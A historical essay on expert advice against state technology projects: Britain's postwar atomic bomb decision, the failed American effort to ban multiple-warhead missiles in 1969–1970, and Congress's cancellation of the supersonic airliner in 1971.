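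The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* places these words at GEN 75 in October 1946, though historians often quote them as if Bevin had spoken them when ministers decided to build the bomb. It also notes that they do not appear in the official record. They come from Perrin's appearance in a 1982 BBC documentary, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the sentiment agrees with what Bevin said elsewhere. At the meeting that approved the weapon, he argued that Britain must not "acquiesce in an American monopoly".

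That meeting took place on 8 January 1947. Lord Portal, who had led the Royal Air Force during the war and now ran the atomic programme, asked for permission to develop a bomb. Attlee took the request to GEN 163, a new committee of six ministers that never met again. It agreed that the work should go ahead in special secrecy. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the President of the Board of Trade, sat on GEN 75 but not on GEN 163. *What's the Context?* (2022), by government historians, calls the absence of the spending ministers "no coincidence".

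The scientists had good reason to object. The war had used up Britain's gold and dollar reserves, the country was living on American and Canadian loans, and early in 1947 factories stopped work for lack of coal. *What's the Context?* accepts that the government could not afford the programme or justify it on economic grounds, but calls the decision to go ahead essential because no weapon would be ready for five years and Britain might need one by then. The same reasoning would justify starting almost any weapon that takes years to build.

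Parliament learned of the project only in May 1948, when the Minister of Defence gave an oblique answer to a question arranged in advance. Churchill returned to office in 1951 and was amazed to find that Attlee's government had hidden £100 million of spending from Parliament.

### The American refusal to share

British ministers had expected to go on working with the Americans. Churchill and Roosevelt had merged their countries' projects in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and in November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister promised full and effective cooperation. But the Americans soon limited this to basic science. In April 1946 Truman told Attlee that he had not committed the United States to helping Britain build an atomic energy plant.

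Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after Brien McMahon, the senator who later campaigned for the Super. It prohibited sharing atomic information, even with allies. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier. The Act took effect on 1 January 1947, a week before GEN 163 met.

American officials also argued that an atomic plant in Britain would be insecure and would not fit the plans for international control that the United Nations was discussing. Attlee replied that the site was for the British government to choose. The Americans knew that Britain was the country most likely to build the next bomb, since its scientists were bringing home what they had learned at Los Alamos. They did not think it was in their interest to help.

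The American refusal to share information made an independent programme more attractive, but Britain already wanted one. In November 1945 Churchill told Parliament that he took it as already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. GEN 75 approved the plutonium reactor eight months before the McMahon Act passed. If the Americans had shared their information, Britain would probably have built its bomb sooner and more cheaply. Ministers might have given up the idea only if the United States had also firmly promised to protect Britain, which it did not do until 1949.

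Attlee later gave this as his main reason. In 1961 he wrote that the United States might have withdrawn into isolation again, and that he could not take risks with British security before the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) existed. In another recollection, which The New World quotes, he said of the Americans, "we couldn't allow ourselves wholly to be in their hands".

### Blackett's second attempt

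Blackett tried again as ministers moved towards their decision. In November 1946 he had what he called a friendly interview with Attlee, and on the 11th he sent him a memorandum on what Britain should do if the United Nations talks on atomic energy broke down. The Royal Society's *Correspondence with Clement Attlee* shows that he also sent copies to Cripps and to John Strachey, the Minister of Food, and that in December he asked to see Attlee again. Of the three ministers to whom Blackett sent the memorandum, only Attlee was a member of GEN 163 and took part in the January decision.

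Blackett got his second interview in February 1947, a month after that decision. The Royal Society's *Correspondence with HM Government re paper on international control of atomic energy* notes that his memorandum became a GEN 75 paper at about the same time, three months after he had written it. The Foreign Office called his ideas "dangerous and misleading rubbish". It objected most to his picture of a peaceful Soviet Union facing an aggressive United States that might start a preventive war.

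This was the weakest part of Blackett's case. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb with the help of spies in the British and American programmes. Critics of his book also attacked this part of his argument. The American physicist Ridenour, in *The Bomb and Blackett*, accused him of letting his political sympathies distort his reasoning and of suppressing inconvenient facts. But Blackett's points about cost and Britain's exposure to attack did not depend on trusting the Soviet government, so officials who thought him naive about Stalin still had to answer them.

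Blackett was also arguing without all the facts. On 17 February, after a discussion with Attlee, he wrote to him that as an outside member of the Advisory Committee he saw only some of the information. He accepted this restriction as right, but asked Attlee to give one trusted adviser, Sir Henry Tizard, access to everything the chairman saw. The summary of this letter in the Royal Society's *Letter from Patrick Blackett to Rt Hon. Clement Attlee* does not mention the January decision.

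Attlee's government wound up the Advisory Committee within a year and turned its physics subcommittee into a separate body that dealt with research, with Blackett as vice-chairman. He could still advise on physics but no longer had a formal say on weapons. He fared better than Oppenheimer, and in the 1960s he was president of the Royal Society and an adviser to the Ministry of Technology.

### Tizard's challenge in 1949

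Tizard was much harder to dismiss as a layman. He had chaired the pre-war committee that promoted radar, and the government had made him chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence in November 1946. From January 1947 he also chaired the committee that advised the Chiefs of Staff on research. He tried to bring atomic weapons under his committees and failed, because Portal had direct access to the prime minister.

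In 1949 Tizard questioned the programme's assumption that Britain was still a great power. He wrote that it was not and never would be again. It was still a great nation, but it would soon stop being one if it kept behaving like a great power. Britain had too few scientists and too little money to do everything, and he thought it could leave the atomic deterrent to the United States and spend more on its other defences.

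The United States had joined NATO in April 1949, which helped Tizard's argument by weakening Attlee's main reason for an independent bomb. But the programme was already more than two years old, and Tizard was asking the government to abandon factories it had paid for. The Soviet test that August also made it harder to argue for stopping.

In 1981 the government was still withholding a 1949 paper in which Tizard argued that Britain should abandon its attempt to become an independent nuclear power. When the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked why, the minister replied that officials had not yet had time to review it (Hansard, 1981).

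Portal was Tizard's main opponent. Wheeler's *The Roles Played by the British Chiefs of Staff Committee* (1988) describes a "Tizard-Portal debate" from 1949 to 1951 about defence priorities and the future of the British deterrent. The service chiefs were then quarrelling over shrinking budgets, the balance between nuclear and conventional forces, and whether to send troops to defend Western Europe. Wheeler found that these disagreements, which might have won allies for a proposal to save money on atomic weapons, did not extend to nuclear strategy, and concluded that historians who concentrate on rivalry between departments miss the beliefs that British officials shared.

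Those beliefs grew stronger in 1950, as the chiefs worried increasingly about depending on the United States and British leaders tried to restrain American actions in the Korean War. Tizard's plan would have left Britain relying on American protection when it feared American recklessness. The first plutonium reactor started up that October, and the programme went on as planned.

### Standing and independence

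Truman approved the Super mainly because he feared that the Soviet Union would get it first. British ministers feared the Soviet Union too, but they also wanted to avoid dependence on the United States. Gowing concluded that the British decision came from an almost instinctive feeling that a great power must have every major new weapon, rather than from an immediate military threat. William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb, said in 1951 that the test of a first-class power was "whether it has made an atomic bomb".

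Evidence about the bomb's military value could do little against this motive. Someone who wants the bomb so that Washington will listen can accept that 200 bombs would not defeat the Soviet Union and still want it. A mutual pledge like the one Fermi and Rabi proposed would not have been enough either. If the Soviet Union had promised not to build a fission bomb, the United States would still have had one, and Bevin would still have had to deal with Byrnes from a weaker position. Tizard went further than Blackett by attacking the ambition itself, but that meant asking ministers to accept a lower place in the world for Britain. In May 1947 Bevin had told the House of Commons that the government did not accept that Britain had ceased to be a great power.

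Ministers seldom tested whether the bomb would bring the influence they hoped for. According to a British Academy account of later cabinet debates, they repeatedly argued that nuclear weapons would give Britain influence with the United States, but rarely explained how. Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952, but the test did not persuade the United States to share its nuclear secrets. Four weeks later the Americans tested Mike, a hydrogen device, which made the British bomb look out of date. Churchill's cabinet decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb as well, and Britain successfully tested one in 1957. The Americans resumed cooperation on nuclear weapons the following year.

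## The attempt to stop multiple-warhead missiles, 1968–1970

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with hydrogen bombs, and American experts were arguing less about the power of a bomb than about how many bombs one missile should carry. The first intercontinental missiles carried a single warhead, but by the early 1960s engineers could fit several. *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), written by a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs after it heard fifteen witnesses, distinguishes two ways of using them. A multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV) drops a cluster of warheads on one target, while a multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) releases its warheads one at a time, changing course slightly between releases so that each goes to its own target.

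Lyndon Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965, and the first flight test was on 16 August 1968. MIRVs were a cheap way to add firepower, as Kieninger (2016) explains in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles at 1,054, and could now double or triple the number of warheads without building another silo. The Pentagon planned to put MIRVs on about half of its Minuteman land-based missiles and on a new submarine missile, Poseidon. Cost estimates ranged from $10 billion to $20 billion.

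### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos and no other nuclear weapons. An attacker has to use two warheads on each silo to be confident of destroying it. The table shows what happens if one country strikes first.

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on each side | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 667 |
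| Silos the attacker can destroy | 500 | 1,000 |
| Attacker's missiles left | 0 | 333 |
| Defender's missiles left | 500 | 0 |

If destroying a silo takes two warheads and each missile carries one, the attacker uses up two missiles for every one it destroys, so it disarms itself faster than it disarms its rival. If each missile carries three warheads, every missile it fires destroys one and a half of the rival's. The attacker gains an advantage once a missile carries more warheads than it needs for each silo. The two countries have equal forces in both cases, so equality does not protect either of them. In a crisis, even a government with no wish to attack might fire first if it thought the other was about to.

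The example exaggerates the danger. If two warheads were aimed at each silo, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying it, both would fail 4 per cent of the time. Forty missiles would survive, and their 120 warheads could devastate the attacker's cities. Both countries also had submarines, which an attacker could not hope to find and sink all at once. MIRVs therefore did not make a nuclear war winnable. Their critics feared that they would make waiting to launch more dangerous in a crisis, and that governments would respond by planning to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, even though the warning might be false.

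The United States had a particular reason to worry, because Soviet missiles were bigger. *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers 1970), a State Department memorandum of March 1970, put the payload of the large Soviet SS-9 at seven times that of Minuteman. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that each SS-9 could carry up to eight warheads by 1978. Four hundred SS-9s could then deliver 3,200 warheads, about three for every American silo. The United States was ahead in the technology, but the Soviet Union stood to gain more once both countries had it.

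### Why a ban had to come before testing ended

Each country could count the other's missile launchers from satellites and watch its flight tests from outside. According to Time's *Busload of Megatons*, the crew of an American destroyer saw an SS-9 drop three separate warheads into the Pacific. But neither country could see how many warheads were inside the other's missiles once they were in their silos. Senator Edmund Muskie explained in the Congressional Record that if the two countries deployed MIRVs, an arms agreement would need detailed inspections on the ground, whereas each could police a ban on flight tests by itself.

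Inspectors would have had to remove the covers from missiles and count the warheads underneath. *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT*, in Time, reported that the Soviet government regarded inspection as a way of opening its nuclear facilities to foreign spies. The House subcommittee thought even the United States might be reluctant to allow it. A test ban avoided the problem because no military was likely to rely on a MIRV it had not tested. Bush had used the same reasoning about the hydrogen bomb in 1952.

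But a test ban could work only until one country had tested enough to trust its weapon. After that, its rival would have to assume that the country was putting MIRVs into silos, and would respond accordingly. The subcommittee called this threshold the "point of no return." In October 1969, the subcommittee found no firm evidence that either country had reached that point. The Pentagon expected to finish its tests in June 1970.

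Some of the subcommittee's witnesses warned that the Soviet Union might cheat by releasing only one warhead in a test, firing over its own interior, or hiding the warheads in clouds of chaff, which confuses radar. Because an MRV test could also look much like a MIRV test, supporters of a ban wanted to prohibit both. Spiers suggested that the two countries announce their permitted missile tests in advance and use agreed ranges. These rules would have made cheating harder but also given the negotiators more to argue about.

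By March 1970 the United States was close to losing its chance to offer the Soviet Union a fair bargain. Spiers wrote that American engineers had tested MIRVs enough to stop testing and still deploy them with confidence. He thought Soviet engineers had not, though the Defense Department disagreed. If he was right, a test ban would have prevented the Soviet Union from catching up while leaving the United States with a weapon it could deploy in secret. Spiers recognised that Soviet leaders might refuse a ban for this reason, but he treated this as a problem for negotiation rather than verification. The Soviet government also had a verification problem, because it could not see inside American missiles. The subcommittee answered that the Soviet Union could learn much from America's open society, and could also check that the United States was not running the further tests that normally follow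 deployment.

### What the advisers asked for

Gerard Smith, who directed the arms control agency and would later lead the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), made the broadest proposal in the spring of 1969. He called it "Stop Where We Are". Both countries would freeze the number of their missile launchers and give up MIRVs, mobile land-based missiles and anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. Even members of Kissinger's staff at the National Security Council came to support the idea.

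Smith was a government official, but outside experts wanted a halt too. Carl Kaysen, formerly Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, warned senators in March 1969 of a more dangerous arms race if Nixon did not seek a ban on both MIRVs and ABMs. That summer the House subcommittee heard from George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, and Herbert Scoville, a former research director at the arms control agency. The subcommittee's report urged the administration to give a MIRV freeze high priority in SALT. The subcommittee did not recommend passing any of the moratorium resolutions that 113 House members had sponsored, because it thought negotiators could handle the details better.

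The arms control agency also had a statutory committee of outside advisers, chaired by John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. It was called the General Advisory Committee but was unrelated to the committee of the same name that Oppenheimer had chaired. Few of its members were likely to oppose a weapon on principle. They included a former NATO commander, Lauris Norstad; a former Secretary of the Air Force, Harold Brown; and the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb. James Killian, the first chairman of Eisenhower's science committee, PSAC, was also a member.

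In March 1970 McCloy's committee recommended that SALT prohibit MIRV deployment, ban flight tests, and allow few or no ABMs. On 27 June it told Nixon that inspections would add very little to American confidence that the Soviet Union was complying. It also pointed out that the United States had never offered a ban without inspections.

By December the United States had begun deploying MIRVs, and the committee suspected that the Soviet Union had begun testing its own. On December 1, McCloy wrote to Nixon to propose a temporary standstill. The Soviet Union would stop flight tests and the United States would accept some restriction on deployment while the two governments negotiated a permanent ban. If the Soviet Union resumed testing, the United States would expect to detect it and could quickly resume deployment. Each country would have paused the work it was then doing, a fairer exchange than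 a test ban alone, but the Soviet Union would still have had no direct way to check American compliance.

McCloy's main reason was that Soviet MIRVs would endanger the Minuteman force. Replacing that force with mobile missiles, new submarines or other systems would cost tens of billions of dollars, which the committee wanted to spend on conventional forces. The committee also thought the public might find an arms agreement "cynical and deceptive" if the agreement allowed warheads to multiply.

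The Senate made a less specific request. In April 1969 Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, urged Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium on MIRV tests. He and more than forty other senators then called for a negotiated halt to both testing and deployment. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a nonbinding resolution that asked for an immediate suspension of the deployment of all offensive and defensive strategic weapons. This would have stopped the deployment of American MIRVs due that summer, but it would have left the Soviet Union free to go on testing.

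McCloy's committee, Smith and the subcommittee all recommended that the United States give up MIRVs only if the Soviet Union did the same. The subcommittee explicitly rejected forgoing them regardless of what the Soviet Union did. Acheson's question from 1949, how to disarm an adversary by example, therefore did not apply to these proposals. McCloy's committee argued that the United States would be safer if neither country had MIRVs, and did not call the weapon immoral.

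### Why Nixon went ahead

The Pentagon's main public argument was that the United States needed MIRVs to get past Soviet missile defences. John Foster, its director of research, told the subcommittee that one large defensive explosion might destroy a whole cluster of MRV warheads. MIRVs would arrive too far apart for that, and there would be enough of them to exhaust the interceptors. Foster concluded that American MIRVs were stabilising, because they preserved the country's ability to retaliate.

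This argument depended on how large the Soviet defences became. The Soviet Union had 64 nearly complete launchers around Moscow, and by March 1970 it had not started building any elsewhere. Critics said that existing American missiles could easily overwhelm them. The Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union might secretly convert its many anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down warheads. McCloy's committee called this a "largely theoretical risk" that further restrictions could make very small. Spiers thought that the United States would need MIRVs if the Soviet Union had extensive defences but not if it had few or none, so he wanted to limit MIRVs and missile defences together.

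Nixon wanted both ABMs and MIRVs. His Safeguard ABM system survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969, and giving up ABMs would have removed the main justification for MIRVs. In July 1970 David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to defend in Congress if the Soviet Union kept some defences around its capital. His remark suggests that he had come to see Soviet ABMs partly as a useful argument for MIRVs.

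The Soviet missile build-up was probably a stronger motive. The Soviet Union was adding land-based missiles quickly, and the United States was not. Nixon compared this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when, he believed, the United States had been ten to one ahead. With the Vietnam War under way, he had little prospect of paying for another large build-up, but MIRVs offered an advantage he could afford.

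The administration also valued MIRVs for bargaining. Kissinger advised Nixon in May 1969 that a moratorium would limit his freedom in arms negotiations, and the White House hoped to use progress in SALT to get Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. Smith argued that a halt to MIRV tests was the one concession likely to persuade the Soviet Union to stop its missile build-up. But MIRVs were useful for bargaining only if the administration was willing to give them up, and Nixon regarded them as the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line".

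The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported him. They objected that a moratorium "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary", and would lack the protections of a treaty. Johnson had faced the same resistance. Kieninger found that Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a MIRV ban in 1968, but kept it out of their opening position because they expected the military to oppose it. They left room to raise it once talks began, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August prevented the talks from starting.

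### Two proposals in 1970

Preliminary SALT talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Nixon did not let Smith raise MIRVs there, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either. When full negotiations began in Vienna in April 1970, each government proposed a MIRV ban that the other had good reason to refuse.

The United States proposed to prohibit testing and deployment but not production, and insisted on inspection. Under this proposal, the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it had a working MIRV, while the United States, which had nearly finished its tests, could have kept making MIRVs and storing them. The Soviet Union proposed to prohibit production and deployment but not testing, and refused inspection. Soviet engineers could then have caught up by continuing to test, while the Americans would have had no reliable way to check Soviet factories and silos for violations. A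 ban on all three activities, without inspectors, would have removed both advantages, but neither government proposed one.

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed the American proposal to satisfy Congress and fail with the Soviet Union. The committee's criticism in December was milder. McCloy wrote that the United States had not yet made a proposal that met either country's minimum need for assurance against cheating. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* reports that Smith had asked in May for instructions that would let him explore Soviet reactions to changes in the American position. By the end of the Vienna round, the United States had moved to a more limited proposal that left MIRVs out.

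Kissinger (1970) answered McCloy on Christmas Eve. He doubted that Soviet interest in a ban was serious, because the Soviet delegation had been "extremely coy" when Americans asked about it. He added that Soviet deployment might already have started and promised that a review of American missile policy would consider the committee's points. The administration did not take up the standstill.

### The case for the decision, and its results

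Kissinger had some grounds for his doubts. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, the Soviet government formally proposed an agreement on ABMs alone in the same month, which would have let it keep modernising its missiles. A ban that included flight tests would also have kept the Soviet Union behind the United States, so its leaders might have refused even the fairest offer Smith could make.

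The committee answered that land-based missiles made up a larger share of the Soviet deterrent than of the American one, so accurate American MIRVs threatened the Soviet Union more and gave its leaders their own reason to want a ban. McCloy admitted that he could not judge what they would decide, but said nobody could know until they received a precise offer. Nixon had forbidden Smith to present "Stop Where We Are" in the talks.

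Defenders of the decision could also point out that most of the danger came from MIRVs that were accurate and powerful enough to destroy silos. Poseidon's warheads were small and its submarines were hard to find, so it was better suited to retaliation than to a first strike. That is a fair argument for submarine MIRVs, but some Pentagon officials weakened it by talking about making Poseidon more accurate against protected targets. It does not apply to MIRVs on Minuteman missiles, which sat in silos that an enemy could attack.

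The best evidence in Nixon's favour is SALT I, which he signed in May 1972. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. The OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* attributes the gap to America's technological advantage, which included more warheads. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, put the totals that June at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. Without MIRVs, Nixon would have had trouble defending those missile limits in Congress. But Smith's plan would have frozen launchers in 1969, when the two countries were close to parity, which would have stopped much of the build-up that the American MIRVs were meant to offset.

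The United States deployed MIRVs on Minuteman in 1970 and on Poseidon the following year. Kissinger told senators in 1972 that it would be extremely dangerous for either country to put "a premium on striking first". At the same briefing he said he was confident that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. Soviet deployment began in 1974, about four years after Kissinger had suggested to McCloy that it might already be under way, so there had been more time to negotiate a ban than he or the committee thought.

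The Soviet Union then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Under some intelligence projections, it would have as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Critics in the United States accused Nixon and Kissinger of giving away American superiority. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

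## The American supersonic airliner, 1969–1971

In 1969, while Nixon was refusing to halt MIRV tests, he also overruled scientists who wanted the government to stop paying for a supersonic airliner. This time Congress sided with the scientists and cut off the money in March 1971, before Boeing had completed a prototype.

The American supersonic transport (SST) project began in response to foreign competition. In November 1962 Britain and France announced that they would jointly build Concorde, an airliner designed to fly at about twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union was working on its own, the Tu-144. Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), warned President Kennedy that a successful Concorde could end American leadership in civil aviation and eliminate more than 50,000 jobs. Horwitch (1982), in *The role of the Concorde threat in the U.S. SST program*, found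 that Kennedy decided quickly after learning that Pan American Airways planned to reserve six Concordes. Kennedy announced the American project on 5 June 1963. According to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, he acknowledged that the decision was "spurred by competition from across the Atlantic".

The commercial case was weak from the start. Primack and von Hippel's *The Supersonic Transport* (1974) points out that Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had itself concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST program". Kennedy wanted the manufacturers to pay a quarter of the development costs. They objected, and two businessmen who reviewed the financing for the government suggested lowering their share to a tenth. Kennedy told Congress that the project should be changed or stopped if engineers could not solve the technical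 problems, if the aircraft would not be profitable, or if its sonic boom disturbed the public too much.

### How the design changed

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as an explosive boom. The boom reaches a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic part of the route. Engineers measure it by the extra air pressure it causes, in pounds per square foot (psf). Kennedy's proposal compared a boom of 2.5 psf to thunder at close range.

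In 1964 the FAA tested milder sonic booms, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot, on the 300,000 people of Oklahoma City eight times a day for five months. At the end, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. More than 15,000 people had complained, and almost 5,000 had filed claims for broken glass and plaster.

Boeing won the design competition with a wing that could swing back in flight, but the machinery for moving it proved too heavy. A larger aircraft with a fixed wing could spread its costs over more passengers. It would also make a louder boom, which might keep it off routes over land, and the FAA's sales forecasts often assumed that it would fly those routes at full speed. The FAA chose the larger aircraft. An official had told *The New York Times* in 1966 that the government was "all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom". Primack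 and von Hippel give these figures:

| | Kennedy's target, 1963 | Boeing's later design |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 lb | 750,000 lb |
| Boom when cruising | Under 1.5 psf | 2 psf |
| Boom when accelerating | Under 2 psf | 3.5 psf |
| Engine noise | No louder than existing jets | Far louder than existing jets |

### The reviews of 1969

Nixon ordered two reviews soon after he took office. Panels of officials from several departments carried out the first. The economics panel seriously doubted that the SST could compete with ordinary jets. The environment panel reported that a very high percentage of people would find the sonic booms intolerable, and that airport noise would lead to complaints and lawsuits. The trade panel concluded that the threat from Concorde was not materialising. It also expected an American SST to worsen the balance of payments, because selling enough of the aircraft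 would require a large increase in foreign travel, and much of that increase would be Americans flying on foreign airlines and spending money abroad.

Lee DuBridge, who had signed the GAC's majority opinion against the Super in 1949, sat on this committee as Nixon's science adviser. In March 1969 he wrote that the government should not subsidise a device with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance".

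Nixon had also asked DuBridge for an independent assessment, and DuBridge convened a panel of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin, a member of PSAC. According to the judgment in a later lawsuit over the panel's report, *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr* (Bazelon, 1971), Nixon asked to see the report when he learned that the panel existed. Garwin's panel was harsher and more direct than the officials. It advised the government to terminate the development contracts and withdraw support from the prototypes. This advice did not depend on what happened to Concorde, but it fell short of a ban, since Boeing could have carried on with its own money.

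On 23 September 1969, about six months after receiving the reviews, Nixon announced that the programme would continue. He asked Congress for $96 million for the fiscal year (Salerno, *Business & Commercial Aviation News From November 1969*), saying he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport". Two Concorde prototypes had flown that spring, and in August his Transportation Secretary, John Volpe, had told him the tests were going well.

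Volpe promised that the SST would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. This answered the main complaint about sonic booms but removed many of the routes that were supposed to make the aircraft profitable. Nixon did not hold to the promise consistently. In August 1970 he told schoolchildren that by 1980 they would fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half.

The White House tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss obtained the officials' papers within months, but the White House refused to give him the Garwin report, saying it contained advice to the president. DuBridge changed sides. In April 1970 he wrote that he now shared Nixon's faith in American industry and that the president had taken a broader view than his advisers. When a congressman asked him about it, he said, "I am a soldier."

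### How Congress changed its mind

Releasing the officials' papers had little immediate effect. On 17 December 1969 the Senate voted 58 to 22 to reject a motion by William Proxmire of Wisconsin to remove the SST's funds, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 224*. The aircraft's chief supporters in the Senate were Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, who represented Boeing's home state of Washington and chaired committees that controlled other senators' projects.

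Opponents outside Congress had been organized since March 1967, when William Shurcliff, a physicist and administrator at Harvard and MIT's electron accelerator, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with the biologist John Edsall. Shurcliff ran the league from home in his spare time, and its membership grew to about 4,000. He sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes, and his handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies to the public. Even people who lived far from any airport could imagine hearing the boom, and the historian Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, considers it the key to the opponents' victory.

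Proxmire held hearings in May 1970. James Beggs, the Under Secretary of Transportation, defended the aircraft as safe, economically sound and superior to its foreign competitors (Beggs (1970), in *Statement of James M. Beggs, Under Secretary, Department of Transportation*). But Russell Train, who chaired the president's own Council on Environmental Quality, warned that 500 supersonic aircraft could raise the water content of the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100 per cent over a period of years, warming the surface and destroying some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Until then, most officials had dismissed such fears as scare stories.

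Garwin testified too. Several committees invited him after DuBridge mentioned in public the secret report, whose chairman Garwin had been. Garwin described how the FAA had relaxed its specifications each time Boeing missed them, until it was doubtful whether the aircraft would fit existing airfields. His most quoted claim was that one SST taking off would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets. He compared 125 decibels for the SST with a limit of 108 for ordinary jets. That difference of 17 decibels corresponds to about fifty times the sound power, but people hear an increase of ten decibels as roughly a doubling in loudness. The SST would therefore have sounded about three times as loud, which was still a serious problem for anyone living near an airport.

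Later that month the House approved the money by 176 votes to 172. Nixon welcomed the result and repeated a pledge that the SST would not go into production "until all environmental concerns have been thoroughly satisfied" (Nixon, in *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*). Truman had also approved the hydrogen bomb without committing himself to production, but in 1970 opponents of the SST could contest the prototypes themselves.

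Other experts focused on the economics. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on the SST as a White House fellow, calculated that it would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747. He helped form a coalition of opposition groups, which persuaded fifteen prominent economists to publish statements against the project. The economists ranged from Milton Friedman, who distrusted government spending, to John Kenneth Galbraith, who generally favoured it. When the Transportation Department sent each member of Congress a map of the contracts their state would receive, the economist George Eads drew another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

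On 3 December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to strike $289.9 million for the SST (Voteview). The House still wanted the project, so Congress kept the whole Transportation Department on temporary funding until 31 March 1971. The next Congress extended that funding for everything except the SST (Eno Center for Transportation, *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act*, 2023). The House turned against the aircraft on 18 March, voting 215 to 204 (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. supersonic project set-back*). Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money. The government had spent $864 million, and Nixon had wanted another $134 million (University Daily Kansan, *SST Funds Severed; Nixon Denounces Move*, 1971). Supporters tried once more in May, but the Senate voted 58 to 37 to remove $85.3 million from a supplementary bill (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*).

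The Senate's reversal came from sitting senators rather than new members. Time's *How the SST Died* noted that seven of the eleven new senators voted against the SST in March, the same margin as their predecessors in December. Some of the sitting senators had run for re-election in 1970, while environmentalists were making the SST an election issue. Some may have voted against it in December because they expected it to survive anyway. By March they knew that their votes could kill it, and a smaller majority still voted against it.

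Primack and von Hippel conclude that environmental concerns made the SST a national issue, but that Congress stopped funding it mainly because it had better uses for the money when the economy was weak and the budget tight. The experts' advice mattered because it gave members a respectable reason to vote no, and because Congress had to approve the funding regularly. Although Garwin had failed to persuade the president, he needed to persuade only a majority in one chamber to block the funding.

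### The lawsuit over the Garwin report

Congress made these decisions without seeing the report itself. Gary Soucie, executive director of Friends of the Earth, and another citizen had sued for its release under the Freedom of Information Act. A district court dismissed the case, holding that the report belonged to the president. On 13 April 1971, three weeks after the Senate vote, the appeals court disagreed. Bazelon ruled that DuBridge's old office was an agency in its own right because it also evaluated federal programmes for Congress, so its reports were agency records.

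The court told the lower court to examine whether any of the Act's exemptions applied, but did not order the government to publish the report. It suggested that factual findings would be harder to withhold than advice. The government released the report before the lower court had to decide, which ended the dispute, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971).

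A concurring judge, Malcolm Wilkey, defended some secrecy, because officials may not give frank advice if they expect to read it in the newspapers. In his testimony, Garwin raised the related worry that a president will choose more docile advisers if less docile ones may help his opponents. But keeping the report secret had allowed William Magruder, the SST programme's director, to tell senators in August 1970 that the government's scientific advisers saw no evidence of significant environmental harm.

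### Why competition was not enough

Foreign rivalry persuaded two presidents to support the SST, and Horwitch thinks it kept the programme alive through the middle of the 1960s. He calls the foreign threat a "shield" against criticism, but it offered little protection because American officials knew about Concorde's problems. Airlines studied its costs, the FAA's staff in Europe followed its delays, and the CIA reported that the British feared they were being led into a disaster. Robert McNamara, who chaired a cabinet-level committee on the SST, said in 1965 that the United States "need not feel the pressure". No senior official took the Tu-144 seriously as a competitor, although it flew before Concorde, in December 1968.

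Most officials thought the United States could let Concorde have a lead of two or three years and still sell a better aircraft. Air India cancelled its Concorde options in 1968 but kept its places in the queue for the American aircraft. If supersonic airliners were going to lose money, the United States would be better off letting Britain and France build them alone. However, the economist Henry Wallich, who did not join the others in calling for an end to government support, thought the United States should build one if Concorde proved viable, even though he saw a strong case for banning supersonic airliners altogether.

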